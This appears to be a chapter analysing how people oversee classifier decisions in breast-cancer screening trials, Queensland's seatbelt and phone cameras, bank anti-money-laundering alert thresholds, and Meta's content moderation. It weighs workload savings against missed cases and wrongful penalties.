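Researchers were studying how to leave some mammograms unread well before MASAI reported its results. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* used 2,652 old examinations, 653 of them with cancer. Skipping examinations with scores of 1 to 5 would have reduced radiologists' reading by 47 percent but left 7 percent of the examinations with cancer unread, while skipping only scores of 1 and 2 would have reduced it by 17 percent and left 1 percent unread.

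Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this loss in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. Their design, decision referral, applies the two-threshold rule to mammograms. The software refers uncertain examinations to a radiologist without showing its own assessment. The upper threshold is a safety net that can catch cancers the radiologist would have missed.

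The researchers simulated this design with past examinations from the German screening programme. The table shows results from two sites whose images they had not used to develop the software. In the three decision-referral rows, only the lower threshold changes.

| | Examinations correctly labelled normal by software | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | None | 87.2% | 93.4% |
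| Software alone | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, low threshold | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Decision referral, middle threshold | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Decision referral, high threshold | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |

On its own, the software was worse than the average radiologist. It was about 91 percent accurate, since nearly all the examinations were normal. The software and a radiologist together did better than either alone, because the software was more accurate than the radiologists on the examinations where it was confident. A classifier can therefore be useful even if it is less accurate overall than the people it assists.

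The simulation probably makes the system look better than it is. It counted only cancers that double reading had found, so it left out those that both radiologists missed. It also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident answer. Vara, the Berlin company that employed several of the researchers, paid for the study.

The decision referral system that Leibig and colleagues proposed also kept a radiologist involved in every case. The software would prefill a report of normal findings for the radiologist to confirm, and would give a warning only if the radiologist judged an examination normal that the software had classified as suspicious. However, a radiologist who confirms hundreds of prefilled reports may not look closely at any of them, and the simulation could not test that.

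### The AITIC trial

The Spanish AITIC trial tested screening in which no person reads the low-risk examinations. It included 31,301 women screened in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024 and used the same version of Transpara as MASAI. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the methods and results, which Elías-Cabot and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in 2026.

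The researchers assessed every examination under two strategies. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read it without AI. In the AI strategy, the software labelled examinations scoring 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read those scoring 8 to 10 with AI support.

The AI strategy left 19,917 examinations unread and reduced the number of readings by 63.6 percent, from 62,602 to 22,768. It found 228 cancers, compared with 198 under the standard strategy, but the recall rate rose from 4.8 to 5.5 percent. This relative increase of 14.8 percent exceeded the 5 percent limit the researchers had set. The published figures imply about 220 more recalls for the 30 additional cancers.

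Córdoba's recall rule may be part of the problem. A woman there is recalled if either reader asks for it, with no consensus meeting, according to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*. A programme with consensus meetings might be able to dismiss some of the extra false alarms.

The overall gain of 30 cancers is the difference between 54 that only the AI strategy found and 24 that only the standard strategy found. The software had put 11 of those 24 in the unread group. The other 13 had scores of 8 to 10, so radiologists read those exams with AI support, but they missed the cancers.

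The low-risk group had 11 cancers in 19,917 examinations, or about one in 1,800. Under the standard strategy, radiologists made 39,834 readings of this group, or about 3,600 for each cancer they found. For the remaining examinations in the AI strategy, they made about 100 readings per cancer. By the cost formula used earlier, finding cancer by reading the low-risk group is therefore very expensive, but missing a tumour is also very expensive.

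The saving looks less attractive for tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. Tomosynthesis accounted for 45 percent of the examinations but nine of the 11 cancers in the unread group. Its overall detection rate was about the same under the AI strategy as under the standard one, and nearly all the improvement came from ordinary mammograms.

The unread group probably had more than 11 cancers, since the trial could identify only those that standard double reading found. The trial also couldn't compare interval cancers between the two strategies, because both were used for every woman. In the comparison of software versions, more than half of interval cancers had scores of 9 or below, and some of these would presumably fall in an unread group.

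In AITIC, two radiologists also read every examination in the standard way, so no woman depended on the software alone and every case it cleared was audited. A programme that adopted the AI strategy would stop these standard readings. Radiologists could double-read a random sample instead, but a sample of 5,000 low-risk examinations would contain only about three cancers that double reading could detect. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, would also reveal some misses, though perhaps not for two years.

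### When there are too few radiologists

Supporters of these systems reply that many screening programmes can't find enough radiologists for double reading. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports a shortage of radiologists and predicts that their workload will grow, because guidelines now also recommend screening for some women in their forties and early seventies. If the alternative is a single reader, a long wait or no screening, double reading is too high a standard for judging AI.

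The trials give a rough estimate of how many women a fixed staff could screen. With 100,000 readings a year, a programme could screen about 48,000 women with Swedish double reading, about 87,000 with the MASAI design, or about 137,000 with the AITIC design.

Radiologists also examine the women who are recalled. At the rates in Córdoba, 100,000 readings a year would lead to about 2,400 recalls under double reading and 7,600 under the AI strategy. The AI figure is higher because the programme would screen far more women and recall a larger share of them. A programme short of radiologists could end up with a queue for follow-up tests instead of one for screening.

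The shortage of radiologists is a strong argument for replacing two readers with one, since MASAI found no loss of detection. It is a weaker argument for removing readers entirely, because a programme that adopted the MASAI design would already have freed nearly half its reading time, though that might not be enough where radiologists are very scarce. Programmes would also need to make sure enough radiologists stay in practice, because those who read fewer mammograms may lose skill.

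### Liability and public acceptance

When a radiologist misses a tumour, a court or a hospital can ask whether a competent colleague would have seen it. If no radiologist looked at the scan, the decision that mattered was the choice of threshold, which the programme and the software company may have made years earlier. It is unclear which of them should be held responsible for a missed cancer. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that Elías-Cabot and colleagues called for more research on the legal and safety questions.

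A programme could point out that the AI strategy found more cancers overall, but this may not persuade a woman whose cancer was in the unread group, especially if it is visible on the image in hindsight. In Córdoba, 54 women had cancers that only the AI strategy found, and 24 had cancers that only the other strategy found. In ordinary use, none of the women who benefited from the AI strategy would know it, so complaints and lawsuits would reflect the system's harms but not its benefits.

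According to DenseBreast-info, a website about breast screening, a radiologist always makes the final interpretation because of legal and ethical concerns and patients' preferences. One possible compromise is to make the human reading quicker. *Workload reduction of digital breast tomosynthesis screening using artificial intelligence* simulated a system in which radiologists read the full three-dimensional images only for high-risk women and a simpler two-dimensional image for everyone else. The researchers argued that this would satisfy women who want a person to look at their images and meet any legal requirement for human review.

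In MASAI, only 172 of 106,106 women refused, which suggests that Swedish women were comfortable with AI support, although they had to opt out to avoid it. At least one radiologist was going to read their images either way, so the refusal rate is weak evidence of how many women would accept a result that no person had checked.

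## Phone and seatbelt cameras in Queensland

The most serious mistake a traffic camera system can make is usually penalising somebody who did nothing wrong, whereas in breast screening it is usually missing a case. Since 2021 the Australian state of Queensland has used roadside cameras to find drivers holding phones and people not wearing seatbelts properly. A classifier discards nearly all the images, and people must confirm an offence before the state fines anyone. In 2024 the classifier made 208.4 million assessments, which led to 114,000 fines.

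### From photograph to fine

The cameras use infrared light and very short exposures, so they can photograph the inside of a moving car at night. Brown and Raj (2026), in *Harnessing AI*, explain that the law requires three images of each vehicle: one of the number plate, one of the driver's head and upper body, and one looking down at the driver's lap. A front passenger may also appear, often less clearly.

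Roadside software flags images of possible offences and sends them to Acusensus, the vendor that supplies the cameras and the classifier. The cameras delete the other images, according to the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024). A reviewer at Acusensus then looks at each flagged image, which software has cropped to protect people's identities, and passes it on only if it seems to show an offence.

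The Queensland Revenue Office, part of the state treasury, does the next check. One officer decides whether there was an offence, and another checks that decision. The office then sends a notice to the vehicle's registered owner, who can pay, name another driver or go to court.

### How many cases survive each stage

The figures in the table come from the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025).

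| Stage in 2024 | Number | Share of previous stage | Share of all assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the classifier | 208.4 million | | 100 percent |
| Reviews at the vendor | 2.7 million | 1.3 percent | 1.3 percent |
| Reviews at the Revenue Office | 137,000 | 5.1 percent | 0.066 percent |
| Fines | 114,000 | 83 percent | 0.055 percent |

The classifier reduced the number of cases for the vendor's reviewers by 98.7 percent. If a review takes ten seconds and a full-time employee works 1,700 hours a year, the 2.7 million reviews would occupy four to five people, and reviewing all 208.4 million assessments would occupy about 340. No team of that size ever existed, because until November 2021 only police officers at the roadside enforced the seatbelt rules. The classifier therefore made a new kind of enforcement practical rather than replacing existing reviewers.

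Only about one in 24 vendor reviews led to a fine. If the reviewers' decisions were all correct, the classifier's precision was about 4 percent, even though it did not flag about 98.8 percent of innocent cases. At the 90 percent specificity used in earlier examples, it would have sent the vendor almost 21 million false alarms.

The classifier can check one photograph for both a phone and a seatbelt offence, so a single photograph or vehicle can account for more than one assessment. If each vehicle led to three assessments, the cameras would have photographed about 69 million vehicles, and about one in 610 vehicles would have led to a fine, compared with one in 1,830 assessments.

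The 114,000 fines in the last row include some that the state later withdrew. The Revenue Office rejected about 23,000 cases, but these were not necessarily all mistakes by the vendor's reviewers. An officer may reject a case for another reason, such as a recorded medical exemption from wearing a seatbelt.

### Why people see so many innocent images

A higher threshold would spare the vendor's reviewers a lot of work. The Queensland Audit Office explains that the high number of reviews lets people check more of the classifier's assessments while its accuracy is still improving. The lower threshold also catches some offences that the classifier is unsure about, and a false alarm does the driver little harm if a reviewer dismisses it.

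Reviews cost little compared with the fine, which is more than 1,000 Australian dollars. An average fine takes 24 vendor reviews, or four minutes at ten seconds each. Images just above the threshold presumably yield fewer offences than average, but even if only one in 1,000 led to a fine, finding it would take less than three hours. A low threshold is easy to justify under Chow's rule, as long as the reviewers stay attentive while dismissing 19 of every 20 images.

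The calculation leaves out the loss of privacy. In about 2.6 million of the vendor's reviews in 2024, a reviewer looked inside a stranger's car and found no offence. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads lists nudity, sexual activity, drug use and domestic violence among the things Revenue Office staff may see, and describes an internal case of unauthorised access to images and disclosure of them. Cropping makes the vendor's reviews less intrusive, but a lower threshold still exposes more people to them.

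The number of images will probably grow. iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reports that the transport department signed a $27.4 million contract extension with Acusensus in December 2024 and was adding cameras. If the threshold stays the same, the review teams will have to grow too.

### The audit of September 2025

The Queensland Audit Office found several safeguards. People reviewed every potential offence before the state issued a fine. The transport department compared the classifier's results with human assessments each week and met the vendor every quarter to review performance. The vendor's contract set accuracy targets. In the Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025), an audit official said that the results of the weekly checks helped to train the classifier.

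However, the department had not carried out the full ethical risk assessment that state policy had required since September 2024. The cameras were already running by then, and the department had assessed privacy and some other risks. The auditors concluded that without the full assessment, the department did not know whether it had identified and managed all the ethical risks. According to iTnews, the department said it would start using the state's framework for such assessments by the end of 2025.

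The missing assessment could matter for some drivers and passengers. Brown and Raj point out that a scarf or hijab can cover a seatbelt, and that the belt may lie at an unusual angle on someone who is short, pregnant or overweight. If the classifier and the reviewers rely on a straight diagonal line to identify a belt, they may wrongly accuse these people more often. The department had considered whether its choice of camera sites could be biased against certain communities, but that would not reveal different error rates among people photographed at the same site.

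### Offences the classifier discards

The public record does not show how many offences the classifier misses. Brown and Raj found no public figures for these or for false alarms. The weekly checks may include some images that the classifier cleared, but the published descriptions do not specify whether they do.

In February 2025 Michael Berkman, a member of the Queensland Parliament, asked the transport minister for both error rates and the share of fines that drivers successfully contested. The minister's answer, in the Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025), gives none of these figures. He said his department no longer held the enforcement procedures and referred Berkman to the Treasurer. That may explain why he could not describe the rules for reviewing fines, but his department still managed the vendor's contract and monitored the classifier's accuracy.

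Deleting unflagged images protects privacy but makes a later audit impossible. The department could have people check a random sample before deletion. The classifier cleared about 205.7 million assessments in 2024. By the formula used for legal documents, a sample of about 5,400 with no offences would show with 95 percent confidence that the classifier missed fewer than 114,000 offences, the number that led to fines. To show that it caught at least 90 percent, the sample would need about 49,000 assessments, again with no offences. At ten seconds each, people could review the larger sample in about 135 hours.

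A missed offence matters less than a missed tumour, because cameras cover only a few roads and most offences go unpunished anyway. But unless the department estimates the miss rate, it cannot tell whether fines are falling because drivers are behaving better or because the classifier is getting worse.

### The 1,842 wrongful penalties

In September 2023 the state government announced that 1,842 people had wrongly received double demerit points, which count towards losing a licence. Information Age, published by the Australian Computer Society, ran the headline "AI Seatbelt Camera Wrongly Fined 1,842 Drivers". CarAdvice's *Thousands of incorrect seatbelt penalties issued in Queensland* also reported wrongful fines and blamed "faulty detection software".

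The Queensland Government's *Urgent review commissioned into Camera Detected Offence Program* (2023) gives a different explanation. Queensland doubles the demerit points for a repeat seatbelt offence within 12 months. When a driver fails to make sure that a passenger is wearing a seatbelt, the doubling applies only if the passenger is under 16. A police officer who stopped a car could find out the passenger's age, but the camera system doubled the points without establishing it.

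The transport minister, Mark Bailey, said that the state had recorded all the offences correctly and that the fines were right. The Information Age article quoted him on this, despite its headline. He is not an independent source, but his account fits the pattern of errors. Everyone affected had at least two seatbelt offences within 12 months, including a passenger offence caught on camera. A fault in image recognition would not have affected only those people.

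The mistake was therefore in the software that applied the penalty rules. When the government announced the fault, 121 drivers were serving suspensions, and another 505 had already served one that was wrongly imposed. Bailey told parliament in *Camera Detected Offence Program* (2023) that his department was contacting the suspended drivers and had appointed the firm Pinnacle QM to lead an independent review.

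The fault lasted 22 months, although people had checked every photograph. More reviewers would not have caught it, because a driver could get the wrong number of points even when the reviewer judged the photograph correctly. The department found the fault by analysing the offences the system had issued. An organisation that audits only its classifier and reviewers can miss errors in later steps.

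### Disputed fines

A misread photograph leads to a wrongful fine only if the vendor's reviewer and two officers at the Revenue Office all miss the error. These checks give less protection if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the vendor wrongly passes on 1 percent of the 2.6 million innocent cases, or 26,000, and each officer would wrongly accept a tenth of those. That would produce 260 wrongful fines if the officers' errors are independent, but 2,600, or about 2 percent of all fines, if the second officer always repeats the first one's mistakes.

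The three people's judgments are unlikely to be independent when the photograph itself is misleading, because they all see the same image. The second officer is also checking a case that a colleague has already accepted. In 2022 a privacy assessment recommended that the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads analyse the accuracy of these quality checks over time. The department had not done so by May 2024.

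Brown and Raj argue that many photographs are too poor to prove an offence. Bright sunlight can wash out part of an image, and a belt can disappear against clothing that reflects infrared light similarly. They found that images were often worse on the passenger's side, yet 63 percent of the seatbelt fines issued to drivers between 2022 and 2023 were for passengers.

Nearly three-quarters of seatbelt fines are for wearing a belt incorrectly, so reviewers often have to judge how the belt is positioned. According to Brown and Raj, if reviewers cannot see the belt crossing the shoulder, they assume it is under the arm. The state has not published its rules for reviewers, so the claim is hard to check. If the claim is correct, adding reviewers would do little to prevent wrongful fines, since all of them would make the same assumption.

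Brown and Raj base their criticism of image quality partly on hundreds of photographs that people posted on social media. These show that some fines relied on very poor images, but not how common the problem is, because drivers with a clear photograph of their own offence have less reason to post it.

Some disputed fines involve facts that a photograph cannot show. At the parliamentary briefing, the committee's chair, James Lister, described constituents who kept a doctor's letter in the car explaining why they could not wear a seatbelt. Police officers had accepted such letters for years, but the letters did not show up in the camera's images, and the state now required a new form. In these cases, every reviewer could read the image correctly and still approve a fine that a police officer would not have issued.

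Drivers can ask the Revenue Office to review a fine, but Brown and Raj report that seatbelt notices do not mention this option. If the office upholds the fine, the driver has to pay or go to court, which usually means at least two appearances. The law presumes that the camera was working correctly. A driver who challenges this may have to pay 8,000 to 12,000 dollars for the vendor's engineers to travel from Melbourne and give evidence.

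The fine is 1,251 dollars. If losing would add 8,000 dollars in expert costs, going to court makes financial sense only for a driver with more than about an 86 percent chance of winning. This calculation excludes the value of avoiding four demerit points, but also lawyers' fees and time off work. Paying the fine would therefore be sensible for many innocent drivers.

The state also has little financial reason to look for its mistakes. Its revenue from all traffic fines tripled to $464.3 million in the financial year before the audit, according to Smy's *Privacy concerns raised over ‘unfair’ AI-assisted mobile phone and seatbelt camera fines*.

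Queensland does not appear to have announced any change to the human checks in 2026. In May, Brown and Raj were still calling for it to publish error rates, clarify the reviewers' rules and run longer trials. They also want the law to protect drivers who took reasonable care to make sure their passengers wore seatbelts.

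## Bank transaction monitoring

Banks must monitor customers' payments for money laundering and report suspicious activity to the government. Like Queensland's traffic cameras, their software flags far more innocent cases than guilty ones, but investigating a payment takes much longer than checking a photograph. A bank can therefore save a lot of money by raising the threshold for an alert, and outsiders rarely see the payments that fall below it. Between 2009 and 2014, U.S. Bank, one of the largest banks in the United States, limited its alerts to the number its small team could investigate.

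### From payment to report

*The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) describes the usual system, in which software compares transactions with rules that describe supposed patterns of crime, such as a series of cash deposits just below the amount a bank must report. Some systems also look for changes in a customer's usual behaviour. When the software raises an alert, an investigator closes it, refers the customer for further background checks, or files a suspicious activity report. In the United States these reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury.

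American banks must report transactions of at least $5,000 if they suspect the money comes from crime or see no lawful purpose for the transaction. Because banks report on suspicion, they seldom learn whether they were right. A specialist told Redhead that fraud victims phone their bank, but "launderers don't leave a calling card". Police also rarely tell banks what happened to a report.

A "false positive" in this field is therefore an alert that an investigator dismissed. Some dismissed alerts may involve real laundering that the investigator didn't recognise, and some reports concern innocent customers, especially at banks that report every doubtful case for fear of a fine.

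### How many alerts lead nowhere

The most familiar estimate is that 90 to 95 percent of alerts are false. In *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on a software vendor's website, Furst (2017) attributes it to a report by the consultancy PwC. That report is probably *From Source to Surveillance* (September 2010), which Redhead lists among the sources for his own range of 70 to 95 percent. If so, the estimate Furst cites is 16 years old and comes from a firm that advises banks on these systems.

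Counts from banks are better evidence. *Getting to Effectiveness* is a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for American banks. Its participants reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about 4 reports per 100 alerts. This ratio only approximates precision, because one report can cover several alerts and some reports start with a tip from staff. Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50 to 60 percent of staff tips lead to a report, compared with 2 to 10 percent of software alerts.

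The share of alerts that lead to a report also varies widely by type of banking. Redhead cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which the share was 14 percent in retail banking, 5 percent for corporate customers, 1 percent in wealth management and 0.2 percent in capital markets.

A suspicious activity report takes 21.41 hours on average, according to another Bank Policy Institute survey described in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*. That is ten times FinCEN's estimate, which the banks say leaves out the work of reviewing alerts.

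Evidence on the reports' usefulness is mixed. In the 2017 survey, the median bank that kept records heard back from law enforcement on 4 percent of its reports. But ABA Banking Journal reports that more than 87 percent of the cases that the tax service's criminal investigators recently recommended for prosecution had a related filing from a financial institution. Both figures can be true if police search the reports mainly after they have a suspect.

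Under Chow's rule, a bank should set its alert threshold by comparing the cost of one more investigation with the chance that it leads to a report. The bank has to estimate that chance from cases close to the threshold, so a high share of false alerts overall does not prove that the threshold is too low. U.S. Bank looked at cases close to its threshold for years.

### U.S. Bank's alert caps

In February 2018 the bank's parent company, U.S. Bancorp, accepted as accurate a statement of facts published by the Department of Justice. The statement describes how the bank set up SearchSpace, the monitoring program it began using in 2004. One part of the program scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. On the vendor's advice, the bank set this part to produce a fixed number of alerts instead of one for every score above a chosen risk level. Even as the bank grew,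 it cut that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009.

The bank said it did this because the other part of the system, a set of 22 rules, was more likely to find suspicious activity. But it also capped alerts from the six rules that usually produced the most. For wire transfers, staff chose which alerts to investigate. In June 2013 the software flagged more than 57,000 customers, possibly including duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

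Another setting stopped the rules from raising a new alert on any account that had already triggered one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), a review of just three rules found that this setting had suppressed about 6,888 productive alerts.

The bank had 25 to 30 investigators for much of this period and 32 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. Competitors were hiring investigators away because the bank paid less than the market rate. In December 2009 the officer in charge of anti-money-laundering work warned the chief compliance officer that the number of suspicious activity reports would be 47 percent higher than in 2007, with only 15.6 percent more staff. He asked for a meeting about hiring, got no answer and asked again in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two more investigators.

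If a bank caps alerts at what its investigators can review, it will miss more cases as it grows. Suppose software ranks 2,000 unusual cases a month, of which 400 deserve a report. The 400 highest-scoring cases include 200 of these, the next 400 include 120, and the other 1,200 include 80. Investigators have time for 800 cases, so 80 that deserve a report go unreviewed. If the bank doubles in size without hiring anyone, and the mix of cases stays the same, investigators can review only the top 800 of 4,000 cases, and 400 that deserve a report go unreviewed.

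| Per month | Before growth | After growth |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that deserve a report | 400 | 800 |
| Alerts investigated | 800 | 800 |
| Reports filed | 320 | 400 |
| Missed cases | 80 | 400 |
| Share of alerts that lead to a report | 40 percent | 50 percent |
| Sensitivity | 80 percent | 50 percent |

The software ranks cases as well as before, but the bank misses five times as many. It also files more reports, and a larger share of its alerts are productive, so a manager who watched only those two figures would think the system had improved. The decision not to hire raises the miss rate to 50 percent without anyone having to approve that rate. The bank can discover it only by investigating cases below the cut-off.

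### Why the bank stopped testing

From at least 2007, U.S. Bank's staff investigated small samples of cases that had fallen just short of an alert. By October 2009 they had tested 47, and 17 of these, or 36 percent, had led to a report. The December 2009 memo incorrectly gives the figure as 26 percent. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 24 to 50 percent. Even 24 percent is six times the ratio of reports to alerts in the Bank Policy Institute's survey.

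Later results were worse for the bank. In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests said that between 30 and 80 percent of sampled cases over the previous year had led to a report, depending on the rule. FinCEN puts the average at 50 percent.

These tests showed that the threshold was too high. At a rate of 50 percent, every two extra investigations would have produced one more report. The tests could not show how much the bank was missing in total, because they covered only the cases nearest the threshold. Lawyers estimate their total misses from a random sample of everything they discard.

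Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them but did not have enough investigators. In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. The reason given in the minutes was that most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The analysis behind this claim covered a small sample of customers, fewer than half of whom had crossed the threshold. The bank stopped mainly because the tests kept finding suspicious activity that it lacked the staff to pursue. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out, partly because he knew that the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), could ask to see them.

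A new anti-money-laundering officer joined in July 2012 and ordered an end to the fixed number of scored alerts. In February 2013 the bank replaced it with fixed score thresholds, chosen to still produce about 500 alerts a month. Monthly alerts then ranged from 380 to 610. A threshold can thus appear to be based on risk when the bank set it to match its staffing, so a regulator needs to know how the bank chose it. The caps on the rules remained until 2014, when a new OCC examiner who had worked at the bank found evidence that it was restricting alerts.

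### The look-back and the penalties

Under a 2015 agreement with the OCC, the bank reanalysed transactions from the six months before it fixed its monitoring. This produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering transactions worth $719 million. About 9 percent of the alerts led to a report, far below the rates in the earlier tests, probably because the reanalysis included cases much further from the threshold.

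FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the late reports, covering more than $318 million, to suppressed alerts. Others resulted from different failures, such as not monitoring Western Union transfers by non-customers. Calculating a miss rate would also require the number of reports the bank filed on time, and the rate would still leave out any laundering the look-back missed.

U.S. Bancorp agreed to a $528 million penalty to resolve the criminal charges, including $75 million for the OCC, according to the Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. FinCEN required another $70 million. U.S. Bancorp (2018) put the total at $613 million. The remaining $15 million was presumably for the Federal Reserve, the other agency in the settlement. In 2020, FinCEN imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer.

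By early 2018 the bank had spent more than $200 million on improving its controls and employed 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts, about eight times as many as it had used to run the earlier system.

The penalties covered more than the caps. One charge concerned Scott Tucker, who moved most of the money from an illegal lending business through the bank. In April 2011 the SearchSpace software raised an alert on an account linked to his brother, and an analyst sent questions to the branch. An employee there was reluctant to contact the customer because of the "valuable relationship". As a 30-day deadline approached, the analyst closed the alert without the answers needed to judge the account and without filing a report. The bank first reported Tucker in November 2013, after prosecutors served it with a subpoena.

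### TD Bank's unmonitored payments

TD Bank did not monitor 92 percent of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* The bank had excluded domestic electronic transfers between banks, most cheques and many other types of transaction from its monitoring software. It also added no new rules to the system from 2014 to 2022, while its executives kept to what they called a "flat cost paradigm". In October 2024, the bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to breaking the law on monitoring and reporting.

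If suspicious payments had been spread evenly across the bank's transactions, even perfect software could have found only 8 percent of them. Tests like U.S. Bank's would have missed the rest, because those tests examine payments that score just below a threshold, and the software never scored these payments. To find such a gap, an auditor has to compare a list of all payments with the ones that enter the system.

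Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank accounts between 2019 and 2023, one of them with help from five bank employees. The bank agreed to pay $1.8 billion in its plea deal. FinCEN, which imposed a separate $1.3 billion penalty, found that the bank had failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion.

### HSBC's machine-learned monitoring

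A classifier that ranks cases better would let the same number of investigators find more crime. HSBC developed one with Google and piloted it in 2021. In *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime*, HSBC claims that it now finds two to four times as much financial crime as before, with 60 percent fewer false positives. HSBC began using the system in Britain in the second half of 2021 and in Mexico and Singapore a year later, according to Celent's *Cloud-Based Financial Crime Detection at Scale*, which describes an award HSBC won for the system.

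HSBC measured these results itself, according to a footnote in Google Cloud's *Anti Money Laundering AI*. HSBC helped build the system and Google sells it, so both benefit from a good result. Celent's account, which Google hosts, mentions a "material improvement" in alerts and in the share of them that lead to reports.

The companies also describe the 60 percent figure differently. HSBC applies it to false positives, while another page from Google Cloud applies it to all alerts. Suppose the old system raised 1,000 alerts, 50 of them productive, and the new one finds twice as many productive cases. If all alerts fall by 60 percent, investigators have 400 to review. If only false alerts fall by 60 percent, they have 480, or 580 if the system finds four times as many productive cases. The improvement would be large either way, but a bank that planned its staffing on the wrong definition could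 have too few investigators.

In 2025 Nish Ranatunga, HSBC's head of financial crime risk models, said that the new system led to more than twice as many suspicious activity reports as the old rules and worked four times faster (O’Donogue, 2025, *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system*). The number of reports is an imperfect measure of detection, because it also rises when investigators become more willing to report doubtful cases. A more convincing test would give investigators cases from both systems, and some that neither had flagged, without telling them which were which.

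Even a very good classifier works with only one bank's data. Redhead, who used to work on financial crime at HSBC, argues that improvements at individual banks will bring only gradual progress, because launderers can spread payments across several banks so that no single bank sees the pattern. He expects monitoring across the whole payment system to work better.

### Testing thresholds and automated decisions

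According to the Department of Justice's statement, an effective American monitoring programme at the time of the U.S. Bank case required managers to test their alert thresholds and document why those thresholds suited the bank's risks. It also required independent validation of the software and enough staff for the bank's risks and transaction volume.

U.S. Bank's validation was also inadequate. The employee who managed SearchSpace wrote the validation himself, then asked a colleague to confirm having reviewed it, assuring the colleague that this did not mean vouching for the system. The manager noted that outside auditors would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, which was far less than the eventual penalties.

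If a bank let AI close alerts, it would need people to investigate a sample of the closed alerts and of cases below the alert threshold, since the software could miss laundering at either point. It would also need enough investigators to act on what the samples revealed.

AI could also increase the number of suspicious activity reports. In June 2026, HSBC (2026) announced a wider partnership with Google that covers financial crime and gives the bank access to agentic AI, software that can carry out a series of tasks on its own. A practitioner quoted by Thomson Reuters expects such software to produce more reports, but not necessarily better ones. American financial institutions already filed 4.7 million in the 2024 financial year. If software makes reports much cheaper to write, banks may need fewer investigators, but the police will have more reports to read.

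## Content moderation at Meta

Facebook users usually find out when Meta takes down a post, and they can appeal. Meta can therefore use human reviewers as a fallback either before a decision, for uncertain cases, or afterwards, for appeals. Since 2025, it has given language models much of the work that reviewers did before a decision, which makes appeals more important. Meta says the models make fewer mistakes than people, but it has published little that would let outsiders check this.

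### From the pandemic to 2023

In early 2020, social media companies sent many moderators home because of the coronavirus pandemic and relied more on software. That April, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that automated moderation should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. York and McSherry (2026), who work for the group, later titled their account *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*.

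Without reviewers to decide uncertain cases, a platform has to either remove some posts that a person would have cleared or leave up some that a person would have removed. If it removes more, it should also expect more appeals, with fewer people to decide them.

In 2023, some posts that users reported to Facebook still got no human review. Meta said it chose which ones people would review partly by how serious the threat seemed and how many people were likely to see the post, but it would not say how many reports it left to software, according to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023). Meta had announced about 21,000 job cuts in the previous seven months, but contractors did much of the moderation, so that total doesn't measure how much the review teams shrank.

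### How a post reaches a decision

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes how Facebook moderated content in the first half of 2025. The Digital Services Act, a European Union law, requires large platforms to publish figures about their moderation.

Rate limits stop accounts from posting or commenting faster than a person plausibly would. Matching software looks for copies of text, pictures and videos that Meta has already found to break its rules. Classifiers look for new violations, and their scores determine what happens to each post. Reviewers see both posts that the classifiers send them and posts that users have reported, with the most urgent first.

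Before launching a new tool, Meta runs it on current posts without letting it act, and people check what it would have done. After the launch, engineers track how many users appeal and how many appeals succeed. If the numbers look abnormal, they may send a sample of the tool's recent decisions to human labellers. Users appeal when their posts are removed, so tracking appeals mostly detects excessive removal. Meta says it also audits random samples of decisions by both software and reviewers.

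The table shows the results for ordinary posts on Facebook in the EU from January to June 2025. Some appeals concern posts removed earlier, so the last two columns are approximate.

| Type of violation | Posts removed | Removed by software | Appeals per 100 removals | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 4 | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 14 | 55% |
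| Restricted goods and services | 1.6 million | 71% | 13 | 39% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 21 | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 23 | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 18 | 16% |
| All types, including others | 23.8 million | 81% | 9 | 35% |

Software made four-fifths of the removals, but more than half of the software's removals were spam. People still made most of the removals for bullying and for violence and incitement, where the meaning of a post often depends on who is speaking to whom. Those two categories and hateful conduct account for half of the removals that people made. If Meta wants language models to take over most human review, it will have to rely on them to judge threats, insults and slurs as well as nudity and scams.

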